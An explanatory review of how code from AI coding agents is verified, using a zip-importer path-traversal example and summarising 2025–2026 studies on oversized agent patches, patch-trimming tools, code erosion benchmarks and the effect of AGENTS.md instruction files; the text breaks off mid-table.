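# Verifying code written by AI coding agents, especially security-sensitive code

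## How coding agents work and what it means to verify their code

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading and editing a software project's files, running commands, and using the results to decide its next step. Well-known examples are Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Earlier AI programming tools suggested a few lines at a time, which a programmer accepted or ignored. An agent takes a request in ordinary English and returns a finished change, sometimes after hours of unsupervised work. Verifying that change means finding reasons to trust it other than the agent's own account of what it did. Verification is most needed for security-sensitive code, where an attacker can exploit errors. This includes code that handles login, access control, cryptography, or data from untrusted sources.

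There is a lot of AI-written code to check. Google (2026) reported in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was generated by AI and then approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous fall. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as of May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines, but lines are about the right unit for measuring how much code there is to check.

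Both companies sell coding AI, so neither is typical. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, looked at public projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source software. They found traces of coding agents in 72% of about 12,800 projects that began after August 2025, against 26% of older ones. (Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, which probably pushes the number up.)

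### One task through the loop

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company runs a web application that stores documents. A developer types a prompt, the instruction for a single task: "Let users upload a zip archive, and import every document in it."

A model alone can only produce text. A surrounding program, usually called the scaffold, gives it the prompt, a list of tools it can call, and the project's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which contains standing directions loaded for every task. The model outputs either a message to the developer or a tool call, such as a search for the word "upload" or a request to open a file. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input, and asks for the next output. Everything an agent does comes from repeating this step, often many times. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a test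 of how securely agents write code, allowed up to 500 turns per task.

In the example, the first few turns go on finding out where the upload code lives and how the application stores a document. Then the agent writes something like this:

```python
for entry in archive.infolist():
    target = os.path.join(docs_dir, entry.filename)
    with open(target, "wb") as f:
        f.write(archive.read(entry))
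```

The agent also writes a test that builds an archive of two documents, imports it, and checks that both arrive with the right contents. The test fails because one of the documents is `reports/march.txt` and there is no `reports` folder to put it in. The scaffold feeds the error message back to the model, the agent adds a line that creates missing folders, and on the next run all the tests pass, including the project's older ones. The agent then stops and hands over a patch, the set of lines it proposes to add and delete, with a short summary. On GitHub, a patch normally arrives as a pull request, a page where people can comment on the change before someone merges it into the project.

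This patch has a serious vulnerability. Whoever makes a zip archive can give its entries any names. If an entry is named `../../app/settings.py`, the loop writes outside the documents folder and overwrites the application's settings. The line that creates missing folders makes this slightly worse by letting an attacker create folders too. Nothing in the prompt, the test or the error message pointed to the problem. Wu and colleagues use an importer like this to illustrate a flaw that a functional check cannot catch.

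### Where a person can check

The developer had a chance to prevent this before the agent started by saying in the request that no file may end up outside the documents folder, but they would have needed to think of the attack first.

Many tools can ask permission before the agent runs a command. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for programmers, reports in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* that many developers turn on auto-accept instead, so the agent acts with the developer's full permissions and little oversight. Permission prompts help when an agent is about to delete a database, but they would have done little in the importer session, because every command was harmless and the harm is in the code the agent wrote.

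That leaves the patch itself, where people do most of their checking, if they check at all. OWASP recommends that a developer explicitly approve every AI-generated change before it merges, and that reviewers open every changed file. Agents routinely change files not mentioned in the request, and reviewers who have the request in mind tend to skip them. It is hard to establish how often anyone reviews these patches. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents, from projects with an organization behind them or at least ten stars on GitHub, and found that a person other than the author had reviewed 44%. The sample is small, and a developer may well read an agent's patch without leaving any public trace, but 44% is still low for code merged into projects other people use.

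Some companies add an automated reviewer. At Anthropic, Claude checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company looked back at earlier failures of claude.ai and estimated that this review could have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before release. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

Someone can also run the finished program and attack it, either after the merge or, preferably, just before. Attacking the importer this way takes one malicious archive and a few minutes.

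### Specifications, tests and oracles

Judging the importer wrong requires a specification, a statement of what the program must do and must never do. The developer's one-sentence prompt was only part of one. The developer never wrote down the rest (leave the settings alone, don't fill the disk, keep one customer's files out of another's folder) and may not have thought of it.

Wu and colleagues reproduce this situation on purpose. Their tasks describe the required behaviour in detail but leave out security. One task comes from a real flaw in a service that runs the operating system's `mount` command. The specification covers what the command must accomplish but not how the program should launch it, which is the step an attacker exploits.

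A test suite is a collection of tests, each of which runs the code on a chosen input and either passes or fails. The test oracle is whatever determines that result. Often it is an expected value, such as the two documents that should be present after a test imports them. It can also be the behaviour of an older version, a rule that the program must not crash, or a person looking at the screen.

A weak oracle can spoil a test that otherwise looks fine. Wu and colleagues built most of their benchmark from an existing collection of real vulnerabilities that came with tests. Their five security experts found that many of those tests inspected the text of the source code instead of its behaviour, so that a candidate solution could sometimes pass a security test by adding the right comment. The experts rewrote the suites. Each security test now launches a proof-of-concept attack, an input or sequence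 of actions that demonstrates the vulnerability in a running program, and observes what the program does. Then they tried to fool their own tests. They took the vulnerable code, pasted in the lines of the correct fix as comments, and kept a task only if its security suite still failed that version. (Readers who go to the benchmark should know that it uses "oracle" for something else, a control run with the correct fix in place.)

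Hidden tests grade the agent's code, but the agent never sees them. An agent that can see the tests can fit its code to those particular inputs. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the agent may build the project, run it, and write any tests it likes. When it stops, the grading system copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh container, rebuilds the project there, and runs the hidden test suites. Everyday development seldom works this way; a project's tests usually sit in the same folders the agent is editing.

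A plausible patch is one that passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. The term comes from research on automatic bug repair, where search programs often found wrong fixes that passed every test. The importer in the example is a plausible patch, but a properly written importer would pass the same tests, so those tests cannot be used to distinguish the two.

### What "it works" leaves out

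People who ask whether an agent's code works may be asking whether it does what the developer wanted, whether it ever does something it must never do, or whether other people can maintain it. These questions can have different answers, and answering them requires different evidence.

Anthropic defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. This definition omits the prohibitions. As evidence that Claude's code works, the company cites how rarely its staff correct Claude or take over mid-task, along with a success rate for whole sessions. A session succeeds if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The importer session was a success by that standard, because the developer asked for imports, got them, and corrected nothing. Both measures are reasonable ways to assess whether an agent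 is useful, but neither would detect the overwritten settings file.

People judge maintainability mostly by reading the code and forming an opinion. Anthropic reports that its staff don't fully agree on how Claude's code compares with human code, though many thought it was worse in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Poor maintainability can cause security problems later. For example, the fix for the importer is a short check that the final path is still inside the documents folder. If the reason for the check is unclear, a person or agent who later tidies the function may delete it. Agents' patches also tend to be longer than the task needs, which makes this problem worse.

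### Why security is the harder question

Examples are decent evidence for a feature. If ten ordinary archives import correctly, the eleventh probably will too. The security requirement has a different form: no archive, whatever it contains, may cause a write outside the documents folder. In symbols, let W(x) be the set of locations the program writes to when it receives archive x, and let D be the set of locations inside the documents folder. A functional test looks at one archive and compares the outcome with the expected one. The security property is

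W(x) ⊆ D for every possible x,

and ten passing tests cover ten values of x.

Features are universal claims too, since every valid archive should import, but the difference is who picks x. Suppose that one in a million of the archives that ordinary users upload would trigger some fault. A thousand tests on randomly chosen archives would then all pass with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. At a thousand uploads a day, users would run into the fault roughly once in three years, which is good enough for most features. But an attacker reads the code, or guesses at a common mistake, and deliberately sends an archive that triggers the fault, so the rarity of such archives offers no protection.

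The dangerous input may also be a sequence of events. For example, a password-reset link should work only once. If it still works after the owner has chosen a new password, anyone who finds the old email can take over the account, even though each click on its own looks like normal use. So a checker has to test different orders of events as well as different input values.

Another problem with prohibitions is that a program that does nothing satisfies all of them. For example, an importer that rejects every archive is safe. Wu and colleagues point out that an attempt that implements nothing would pass all their security tests, so their main score counts only code that passes both the functional and security suites. The best of the six agents they tried did so on about a quarter of the tasks.

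One successful attack proves that a property fails, but a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it holds, because the attacks may have been poor. Proving that it holds requires an argument that covers all inputs, and even that argument would cover only the properties someone thought to write down.

The job is tractable because programmers keep making the same mistakes. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, is the standard catalogue of types of security flaw and gives each type a number. The importer's flaw is CWE-22, path traversal, in which the program builds a file path from external input without keeping the path inside the intended folder. CWE-78 is command injection, in which the program pastes external input into a command for the operating system. If a service builds its `mount` command that way, a user who gives the disk name as `disk1;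 rm -rf /data` makes the server mount a disk and then delete a folder. A known instance of a flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number, from a separate list.

The catalogue gives a checker something to try where the specification gives no guidance. This helps a lot with path traversal and command injection, because hardly any application is meant to let strangers overwrite its files or run commands on its server. It helps much less when the rule is specific to the project. For example, the company has to decide whether a support employee may open a customer's private documents, and no general catalogue contains the answer. In Wu and colleagues' trials, agents almost never secured code against weaknesses that depended on an unstated policy.

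## Why coding agents write more code than the task needs

Agents' patches are about twice as long as the patches developers write for the same problems. Most of the extra length is tests and leftover scripts. The rest is extra code in the program itself, which matters more because it runs.

SWE-bench Verified, the usual benchmark for coding agents, contains 500 real issues from Python projects, each with the developers' own fix and hidden tests. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) took 28 systems from the benchmark's public leaderboard and compared each patch that passed the tests with the developers' fix for the same issue. The median system changed 121.78% more lines than the developers (counting additions and deletions), edited 13% more files, and added 43.99% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through code that goes up by one with every `if`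 or loop. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did.

These percentages are averages of ratios, so very short fixes strongly affect them. If a developer changes one line and an agent changes ten, that issue counts as +900%. One system, built on the model GLM 4.6, averaged +15,143%. Of its 341 successful patches, 320 included edits to tests or reproduction scripts, which agents write to trigger a bug before fixing it. Such files can't account for all the extra lines, because Trae, the system that solved the most issues, left none of them in its successful patches and still changed 98% more lines than the developers.

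*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compared 6,728 patches from 18 models with developers' patches on the same benchmark. Agents changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers, close to Luo and colleagues' figure, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. The study also estimated that, on average, 11% of the code in an agent's patch was not needed for the fix. By the same measure, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than the developers did.

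The 1.09 is a median, so it doesn't depend on how large the largest patches are, whereas a minority of enormous patches can dominate an average of ratios. Together, the two studies suggest that a typical agent patch has only slightly more program code than a developer's, but that some have far too much.

### Leftovers from failed attempts

The best-documented cause is simple: agents try things that don't work and then leave them in. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, call the result "code slop" and define it as

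slop = len(P) − len(P*)

where P is the agent's patch, len counts added and deleted lines, and P* is the shortest patch that still does the task and that can be made by deleting parts of P. By this definition, tidy and readable code is slop if the fix works without it.

The paper's main example is a memory leak in the Linux kernel. SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold, made one edit and ran the test, which failed. It made a second edit without undoing the first, and the test failed again. In the third round it made three more edits and the test passed. The final patch contained all five edits, which changed 21 lines. Only one of them, three lines long, fixed the leak, and it was identical to the human fix. The other 18 lines were slop.

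An agent normally stops working once the test passes. Edits left over from abandoned attempts don't make the test fail, so nothing prompts the agent to remove them. A developer would often review the whole change and revert these edits before showing it to anyone.

If a fix still works after an edit is deleted, that is direct evidence that the edit was a leftover, so this cause is well established for the patches where it occurs. But Mathai and colleagues examined 327 successful SWE-agent patches from SWE-bench Verified and found nothing to remove in 237 of them. Leftovers also can't explain code that is long-winded but does something. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that handled four connection settings with four nearly identical `if` blocks. Deleting any one block would break something, but a single loop does the same job.

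### Trimming a finished patch

If leftovers come from failed attempts, the record of those attempts should help find them. TRIM, an algorithm by Mathai and colleagues, uses this record. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to keep or drop the five edits in the kernel patch, and one kernel test takes about 30 minutes, so testing every combination is slow even for a small patch.

TRIM first groups the edits by attempt, meaning everything the agent changed between one test run and the next. It removes a group and runs the test. If the test still passes and the patch is shorter, TRIM leaves the group out; otherwise it puts the group back. It then regroups the remaining edits by file and repeats the process, and finally tries removing them one at a time. In the kernel example, TRIM removes the first and second attempts in one step each, then two of the three edits from the last attempt. A repeat mode continues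 until removing any single remaining edit would make the test fail.

TRIM removed between 17.9% and 32.9% of the changed lines in agents' multi-edit fixes for 293 kernel bugs, depending on the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 20% of the changed lines in existing files, and 63.5% when new files were included. About half of what it removed there was scratch scripts, and another third was build and configuration files. Only three of 330 fixes stopped passing the hidden tests.

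TRIM treats a line as unnecessary if the available tests pass without it, which is a risky rule for security. In the zip importer from the previous section, this rule would remove the check that keeps files inside the documents folder, because the project's tests pass with or without it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports that 33% of the code in developers' own patches looked unneeded when judged by tests alone, which gives an idea of how far that standard can mislead.

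Mathai and colleagues also tested a seemingly easier method on the kernel fixes, asking agents to shrink their own patches. They mostly used Gemini 3 Flash and let the agent run the same tests as TRIM. Given only the finished patch, agents removed 2% to 6% of the lines. Given only the record of how the patch was made, they removed 10% to 13%, but between a quarter and nearly half of the attempts were invalid. Some brought the bug back, and others made the patch longer. Gemini 3 Flash is a small, cheap model, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no better on the one scaffold where they tried it, removing about 10% compared with TRIM's 33%.

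Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each long patch with its issue and the surrounding code, and asked for a shorter version. The patches became much shorter, but fewer of them worked. SWE-agent's patches went from 691% longer than the developers' to 42% longer, with a net loss of 30 of its 333 working fixes. The other three systems in the experiment had net losses of between 29 and 44 each.

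The researchers also trained their own tool, RECAP, a model of moderate size, solely to trim patches. To create training examples, they had another model inflate concise developer patches with needless helpers, rewritten functions and explanatory comments. RECAP learned to turn the inflated patches back into the originals. After this first stage it removed too much code, and the four systems solved an average of 276 issues each with its help, compared with 293 using the same model before training. In a second stage, the researchers used pairs of patches to train RECAP to prefer the developer's version over a longer one of its own. The average rose to 332, slightly above the 325 that the systems solved without trimming, and the patches went from 242% longer than the developers' to 4% longer.

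That average doesn't show how many patches RECAP broke. Across the four systems, it broke 93 of 1,300 working patches, about 7%, and repaired 121 that had been failing. The repairs mean that some superfluous edits were causing the failures. But a team with a working fix has little use for a tool that breaks one in fourteen, unless the team can test the result. RECAP also has a mode that runs tests and returns the original patch if the shorter one fails. The experiment used the benchmark's own tests, so this mode could not replace a working patch with a broken one, and its higher scores are weak evidence of how well it would work with an ordinary project's tests.

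### What else makes patches long

Luo and colleagues also looked for features that the systems with long patches had in common. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly produced patches 406% longer than the developers', compared with 96% longer for systems that don't. The twelve highest-ranked systems also wrote longer patches than the twelve lowest-ranked (223% longer than the developers', compared with 118%). Explicit instructions to keep the change small made little difference. Patches averaged 209% longer than the developers' in systems with such instructions and 191% longer in systems without them.

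The gap between 406% and 96% looks huge, but a few extreme systems are responsible for much of it. The researchers also report Cliff's delta, a measure that ignores how extreme the extremes are. If X is a random patch from a system that revises and Y is one from a system that doesn't, with each length taken relative to the developers' fix, then

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y) = 0.21.

Ignoring ties, the revising system's patch is the longer one about 60% of the time. That is a real tendency, though a modest one.

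They also name broad context as a factor, meaning that systems make wider changes when they show the model more of the codebase. The evidence for this is weaker. Systems that select code by its structure had the shortest patches, at +73%, and those with access to the full repository averaged +221%. But the longest patches, at +300%, came from systems that show the model a fixed window of text, which is a narrow context. The way the context is organised may matter more than the amount.

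These findings are associations, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The systems differ in many ways, and a team that builds in repeated revision probably makes other choices that affect length. One comparison in their data holds the model roughly constant. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps instead of letting the model decide what to do next, wrote patches 18% longer than the developers' with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote patches 1,009% longer than the developers', and 136 of its 168 successful patches contained edits to tests or reproduction scripts. Agentless also solved more issues, 254 of the 500. So the way a scaffold runs the model can make patches much longer without making them more likely to be correct, at least with a model from 2024.

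Many researchers suspect that training is behind the rest. Developers of coding models use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Suppose the score is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. The 3-line kernel fix and the 21-line one then earn exactly the same, and training gives the model no reason to prefer the short one. If an extra fallback or defensive check makes the tests even slightly more likely to pass, training favours adding it. A score with a price on length, such as

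score = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) − λ × (lines changed),

would push the other way, at the risk of teaching the model to leave out things that the tests don't cover.

ETH SRI, a research group in Zurich, found that most models will edit code that needs no change. It offers a version of this explanation, that training has rewarded models for producing patches but not for concluding that none is needed. The idea is plausible, and RECAP's second stage shows that training against long patches can shorten them without losing fixes overall, but that doesn't establish why today's models write long patches. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without a length penalty, and none of these studies did that. Models also learn from huge amounts of human code, much of it wordy tutorials and boilerplate, which could produce the same habits regardless of the reward.

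### When an agent builds on its own code

SWE-bench gives an agent a codebase that people wrote and asks for one change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own earlier code. It has 36 problems, split into a total of 196 stages. One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first stage covers Python files, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and later stages add matching on code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. At each stage the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote in the previous stage, but no tests and no memory of the earlier conversation. An agent that hard-coded Python throughout the tool in the first stage has more code to change in the second.

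The researchers measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once:

verbosity = (flagged or duplicated lines) / (all lines).

Erosion captures the habit of stuffing new features into functions that are already too complicated. Each function f gets a mass based on its cyclomatic complexity CC and its number of source lines SLOC,

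mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f),

and erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 12 and 100 lines has mass 12 × 10 = 120. Ten small functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines have mass 12 each, or 120 together, so erosion is 120/240 = 0.5. If an agent adds a feature by putting six more branches and 44 more lines into the big function, its mass rises to 18 × 12 = 216 and erosion goes up to 0.64. If the agent writes two new small functions instead, erosion falls to 0.45.

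Agents usually did the former. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By the end, it repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. Average verbosity was 0.44 for the agents' code and 0.19 for the projects, and average erosion was 0.68 against 0.34. The agents' code also got worse several times faster per step.

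The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The projects are mostly maintained software that people have had years to clean up, whereas the agents wrote new programs in a few sessions. Each agent step adds a whole set of features, while each step for a human project is the change between two commits sampled from its history, which may involve much less work or much more. The patterns counted as wasteful code came partly from observed agent output and complaints on social media, so the verbosity score is most sensitive to the kinds of waste agents are known to produce. Even so, only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One was Hugging Face's transformers library, which repeats similar code for each family of models.

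It is also unclear how much harm the decline does. Erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next stage (−0.02). Code length was a better predictor, correlating −0.21 with passing the next stage and 0.50 with its cost. Later stages tend to have both longer code and harder requirements, so some of this correlation would appear whatever the agent wrote.

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether agents would write better code if asked to. They compared their plain prompt, which only tells the agent to solve the problem, with an "anti-slop" prompt that lists habits to avoid, such as needless defensive checks, trivial wrappers and enormous functions.

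| Model | Prompt | Stages fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The prompt made the code much cleaner from the start, but in most cases the code still got worse over later stages, and GPT-5.5 solved noticeably fewer stages with the prompt. A second prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, had a similar but weaker effect on quality and also reduced GPT-5.5's correctness somewhat. The models tested are no longer current. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard also lists nothing newer than GPT-5.5, and its verbosity scores differ somewhat from the paper's, though the ranking at the top is the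 same.

### Whether more code means worse code

A program that is twice as long usually contains about twice as many flaws, even if the person or agent who wrote it was just as careful. The claim that agents write worse code is about the number of flaws per line, but many of the figures people cite for it are total flaw counts, which can rise just because the programs are longer.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes over time in 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with those in 1,380 matched projects that had not. It identified adopters by their Cursor configuration files. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Quality declined more lastingly, with a 30% rise in warnings from SonarQube, a tool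 that scans code for likely bugs, security problems and poor style, and a 42% rise in total code complexity.

The warning and complexity figures are both totals for the whole codebase. The third quality measure, the percentage of duplicated lines, already accounts for size, and it did not change significantly. When He and colleagues used a second model that accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor's effect on warnings disappeared, but complexity was still 9% higher than in comparable projects. So most of the apparent decline in quality, including the increase in warnings, came from the projects having more code. The remaining 9% is evidence that the code itself was harder to follow, but it is much weaker evidence than the headline figure. Some projects in the comparison group were probably using other AI tools too, which would make any difference look smaller than it is.

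For security, however, the number of flaws matters, not just their density, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw, however many sound lines surround it. Extra code with the usual density of flaws adds more of them, and if nobody needed the code, no useful feature offsets the added risk. The risk also depends heavily on where the code is. A leftover script that nothing runs gives an attacker very little, while an unrequested upload page on a public server may give them a way in.

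### What extra code costs a reviewer, and when it is worth having

Someone reviewing the 21-line kernel patch has to work out what each of the five edits does, why it is there and whether it affects the others. Four of the edits have no good reason to be there, but the reviewer can't know that in advance. Checking them takes time away from the three lines that change how the kernel manages memory. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers rejected large patches mainly because of unnecessary or unrelated changes, and much less because of their size. Orlanski and colleagues cite studies of agents' pull requests in which reviewers routinely deleted whole methods that the change didn't need.

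The total harm from the extra code is hard to measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers judged agents' patches as they would any contribution. Adjusted for how often the same maintainers rejected human patches, the share they would have merged was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the automated tests. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, but also fixes that didn't work or broke something else, so excess code explains only part of the gap.

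The shortest patch is not always the best one, though. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a small scheduling library work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task. The developers' version had also defined an alias for the whole module, which later code in the project relied on. When that later code was added to the agent's version, the names it needed were missing and 8 of 10 tests failed. This was partly bad luck, since people had written the later code for the developers' version. But a tool that trims patches and runs only the first task's tests might well have removed the alias.

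Extra checks need the same kind of judgement. The fix for the zip importer is a few lines that the developer never asked for and that no ordinary archive will ever trigger:

```python
root = os.path.realpath(docs_dir)
target = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(root, entry.filename))
if os.path.commonpath([root, target]) != root:
    raise ValueError("entry is outside the documents folder")
```

These lines belong there because the file name comes from an untrusted source and nothing earlier in the program has checked it. Repeating the check in three internal functions that only receive `target` after this point would mostly give people more code to read. It could also do harm if someone later fixes one copy and forgets the others.

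A check is usually worth adding where untrusted data enters the program, or just before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting files or moving money. It is worth much less where the surrounding code already guarantees the condition. Some defensive code is harmful. If an agent wraps the import loop in a `try` block that catches every error and continues, the check above still stops the malicious file, but the import appears to succeed and nobody learns of the attempted attack.

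## How prompts and project instruction files compare as controls

A developer can ask an agent for shorter patches, or for a check on every file path, in the prompt for one task or in the project's instruction file. Either way, the request becomes text in the model's input. Agents follow some of these requests almost every time and others almost never.

### How each reaches the model

At the start of a session, the scaffold assembles the model's input. It begins with the system prompt, which the company that makes the agent writes and most users never change. Claude Code then adds the project's CLAUDE.md as a user message, according to the third-party guide Plannotator. The developer's prompt states the task. Every tool call after that adds to the input, so by the time the agent writes its tenth function, a lot of code and command output separates that function from both CLAUDE.md and the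 developer's prompt.

Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as context, "not enforced configuration". The agent can finish its work without anything checking that work against the file. The rules also reach the agent only if its scaffold looks for the right file name. Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md by default when McMillan (2026) tested it for *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*. A project that kept its rules only in AGENTS.md therefore gave Claude Code no rules unless someone added a line to CLAUDE.md to import them.

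A prompt can be as specific as the developer likes. For the zip importer, it could include a rule that no entry may end up outside the documents folder. An instruction file applies to the importer, a spelling correction and a database migration, so its rules have to make sense for all of them. General rules also conflict with one another. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes transcripts from the company's own staff in which a single request contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The conflicts arose between the system prompt, the user's request and skills, which are instruction files that the agent loads only when they seem relevant. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to do extra reasoning to do so.

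Instruction files also go out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed a stale file in about 90% of choices. A developer would probably notice an outdated rule while typing it into a prompt, but may not have reread the instruction file in months.

Few project instruction files deal with security. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, surveyed 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects and found that 75.9% explained how to run tests, 70.8% gave implementation details and 68.1% described the architecture. An earlier version of the paper reported that only 14.5% of files mentioned security. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, extracted 8,726 explicit, concrete instructions from another collection of files and classed 118, or 1.4%, as security instructions.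 In most projects, then, any security requirement has to come from the prompt.

### Whether instruction files help agents finish tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. It covered four agents: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with the open model Qwen3-30B-Coder. One set of tasks was SWE-bench Lite, 300 issues from popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file, so the researchers had the agents generate the files with the commands that the agents' makers recommend. The researchers also built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had supplied their own instruction files. A task counted as solved if the agent's patch passed all the tests.

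| Tasks | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (300) | 48.8% | 48.3% | none available |
| New benchmark (138) | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

These are averages over the four agents. Neither kind of file made a statistically significant difference compared with no file. Developers' files may help a little (p = 0.21), but the new benchmark is too small to tell. Each agent tried each task once, and its success rate on that benchmark has a standard error of about four percentage points. Agents did significantly better with developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038). Only Claude Code did worse with developers' files than with none, solving 70.3% of the new tasks instead of 73.2%.

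McMillan cites an earlier version of the paper for the claim that instruction files tend to reduce success. The current version doesn't support that claim, but it still reports that the files raise costs. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new benchmark, and developers' files raised it by about 19%.

The extra cost came largely from agents following the instructions in the files. For example, agents used uv, a tool that installs Python packages and runs Python programs, 1.6 times per task when the instruction file named it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Projects that mention uv are presumably also the ones set up to use it, which may explain some of the gap. With a file present, agents also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the testing advice from generated files, GPT-5.2's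 cost on the new benchmark fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, and its success rate hardly changed.

Descriptions of how the project is organised were less useful. Agents that had them didn't take meaningfully fewer steps to first open a file that the real fix changed. Most of the generated text probably repeated what the agent could find elsewhere. When the researchers removed all other documentation from the projects, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average. This suggests that an instruction file should contain what the rest of the project doesn't. However, the tasks were all in Python, which models know well, and the study didn't measure whether the code was secure.

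Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result in July 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The experiment used 17 tasks from three Python projects (15 of them for Claude). It repeated each task three times under each of three conditions, for 288 scored runs. The agent had either no instruction file, the full text of AGENTS.md from the start, or a set of topic files it could consult.

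| Agent | No file | Full AGENTS.md | Topic files on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

This is weak evidence that files have no effect. In Khatri's simulations, an experiment of this size missed a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time. The failed patches are more informative. One passed 109 tests and failed one because it retried a request after authentication had failed, instead of refreshing the login token beforehand. A description of the project's layout and style would not have prevented that. Khatri also reran that task and another near-miss, and adding the real AGENTS.md never enabled the agent to solve a task it had been failing.

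One file did seem to change how an agent worked. The AGENTS.md of opshin, a compiler project, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per task instead of 3.67, and finished in 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The comparison covered only a handful of tasks and the difference was not statistically significant, but the effect is plausible because the agent could otherwise learn how long the suite takes only by waiting 20 minutes.

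Warnings like this may help explain why Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that such files save time. They gave Codex 124 small tasks from 10 projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, median running time was 28.6% lower and median output tokens (the word fragments the model writes) were 16.6% lower. They didn't score the code for correctness.

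The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Gloaguen and colleagues'. Nearly all the tokens in an agent's run are input, and the median total number of tokens in Lulla and colleagues' experiment was about the same with and without the file. Lulla and colleagues also chose tasks in which developers had changed at most 100 lines, and kept only files that described both the project's conventions and its architecture. Good instructions may save more time on a small task, where finding the right code is a large part of the work, but neither study tested this.

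### How often agents follow a rule in the file

Agents' use of uv is limited evidence that they follow instruction files closely, because an agent needs some tool to run tests and the file provides one. Rules that don't help the agent finish the task are a harder test of compliance.

Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added one such rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks. The agent had to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and counted a session as compliant only if every relevant function had the comment.

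| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment ...") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
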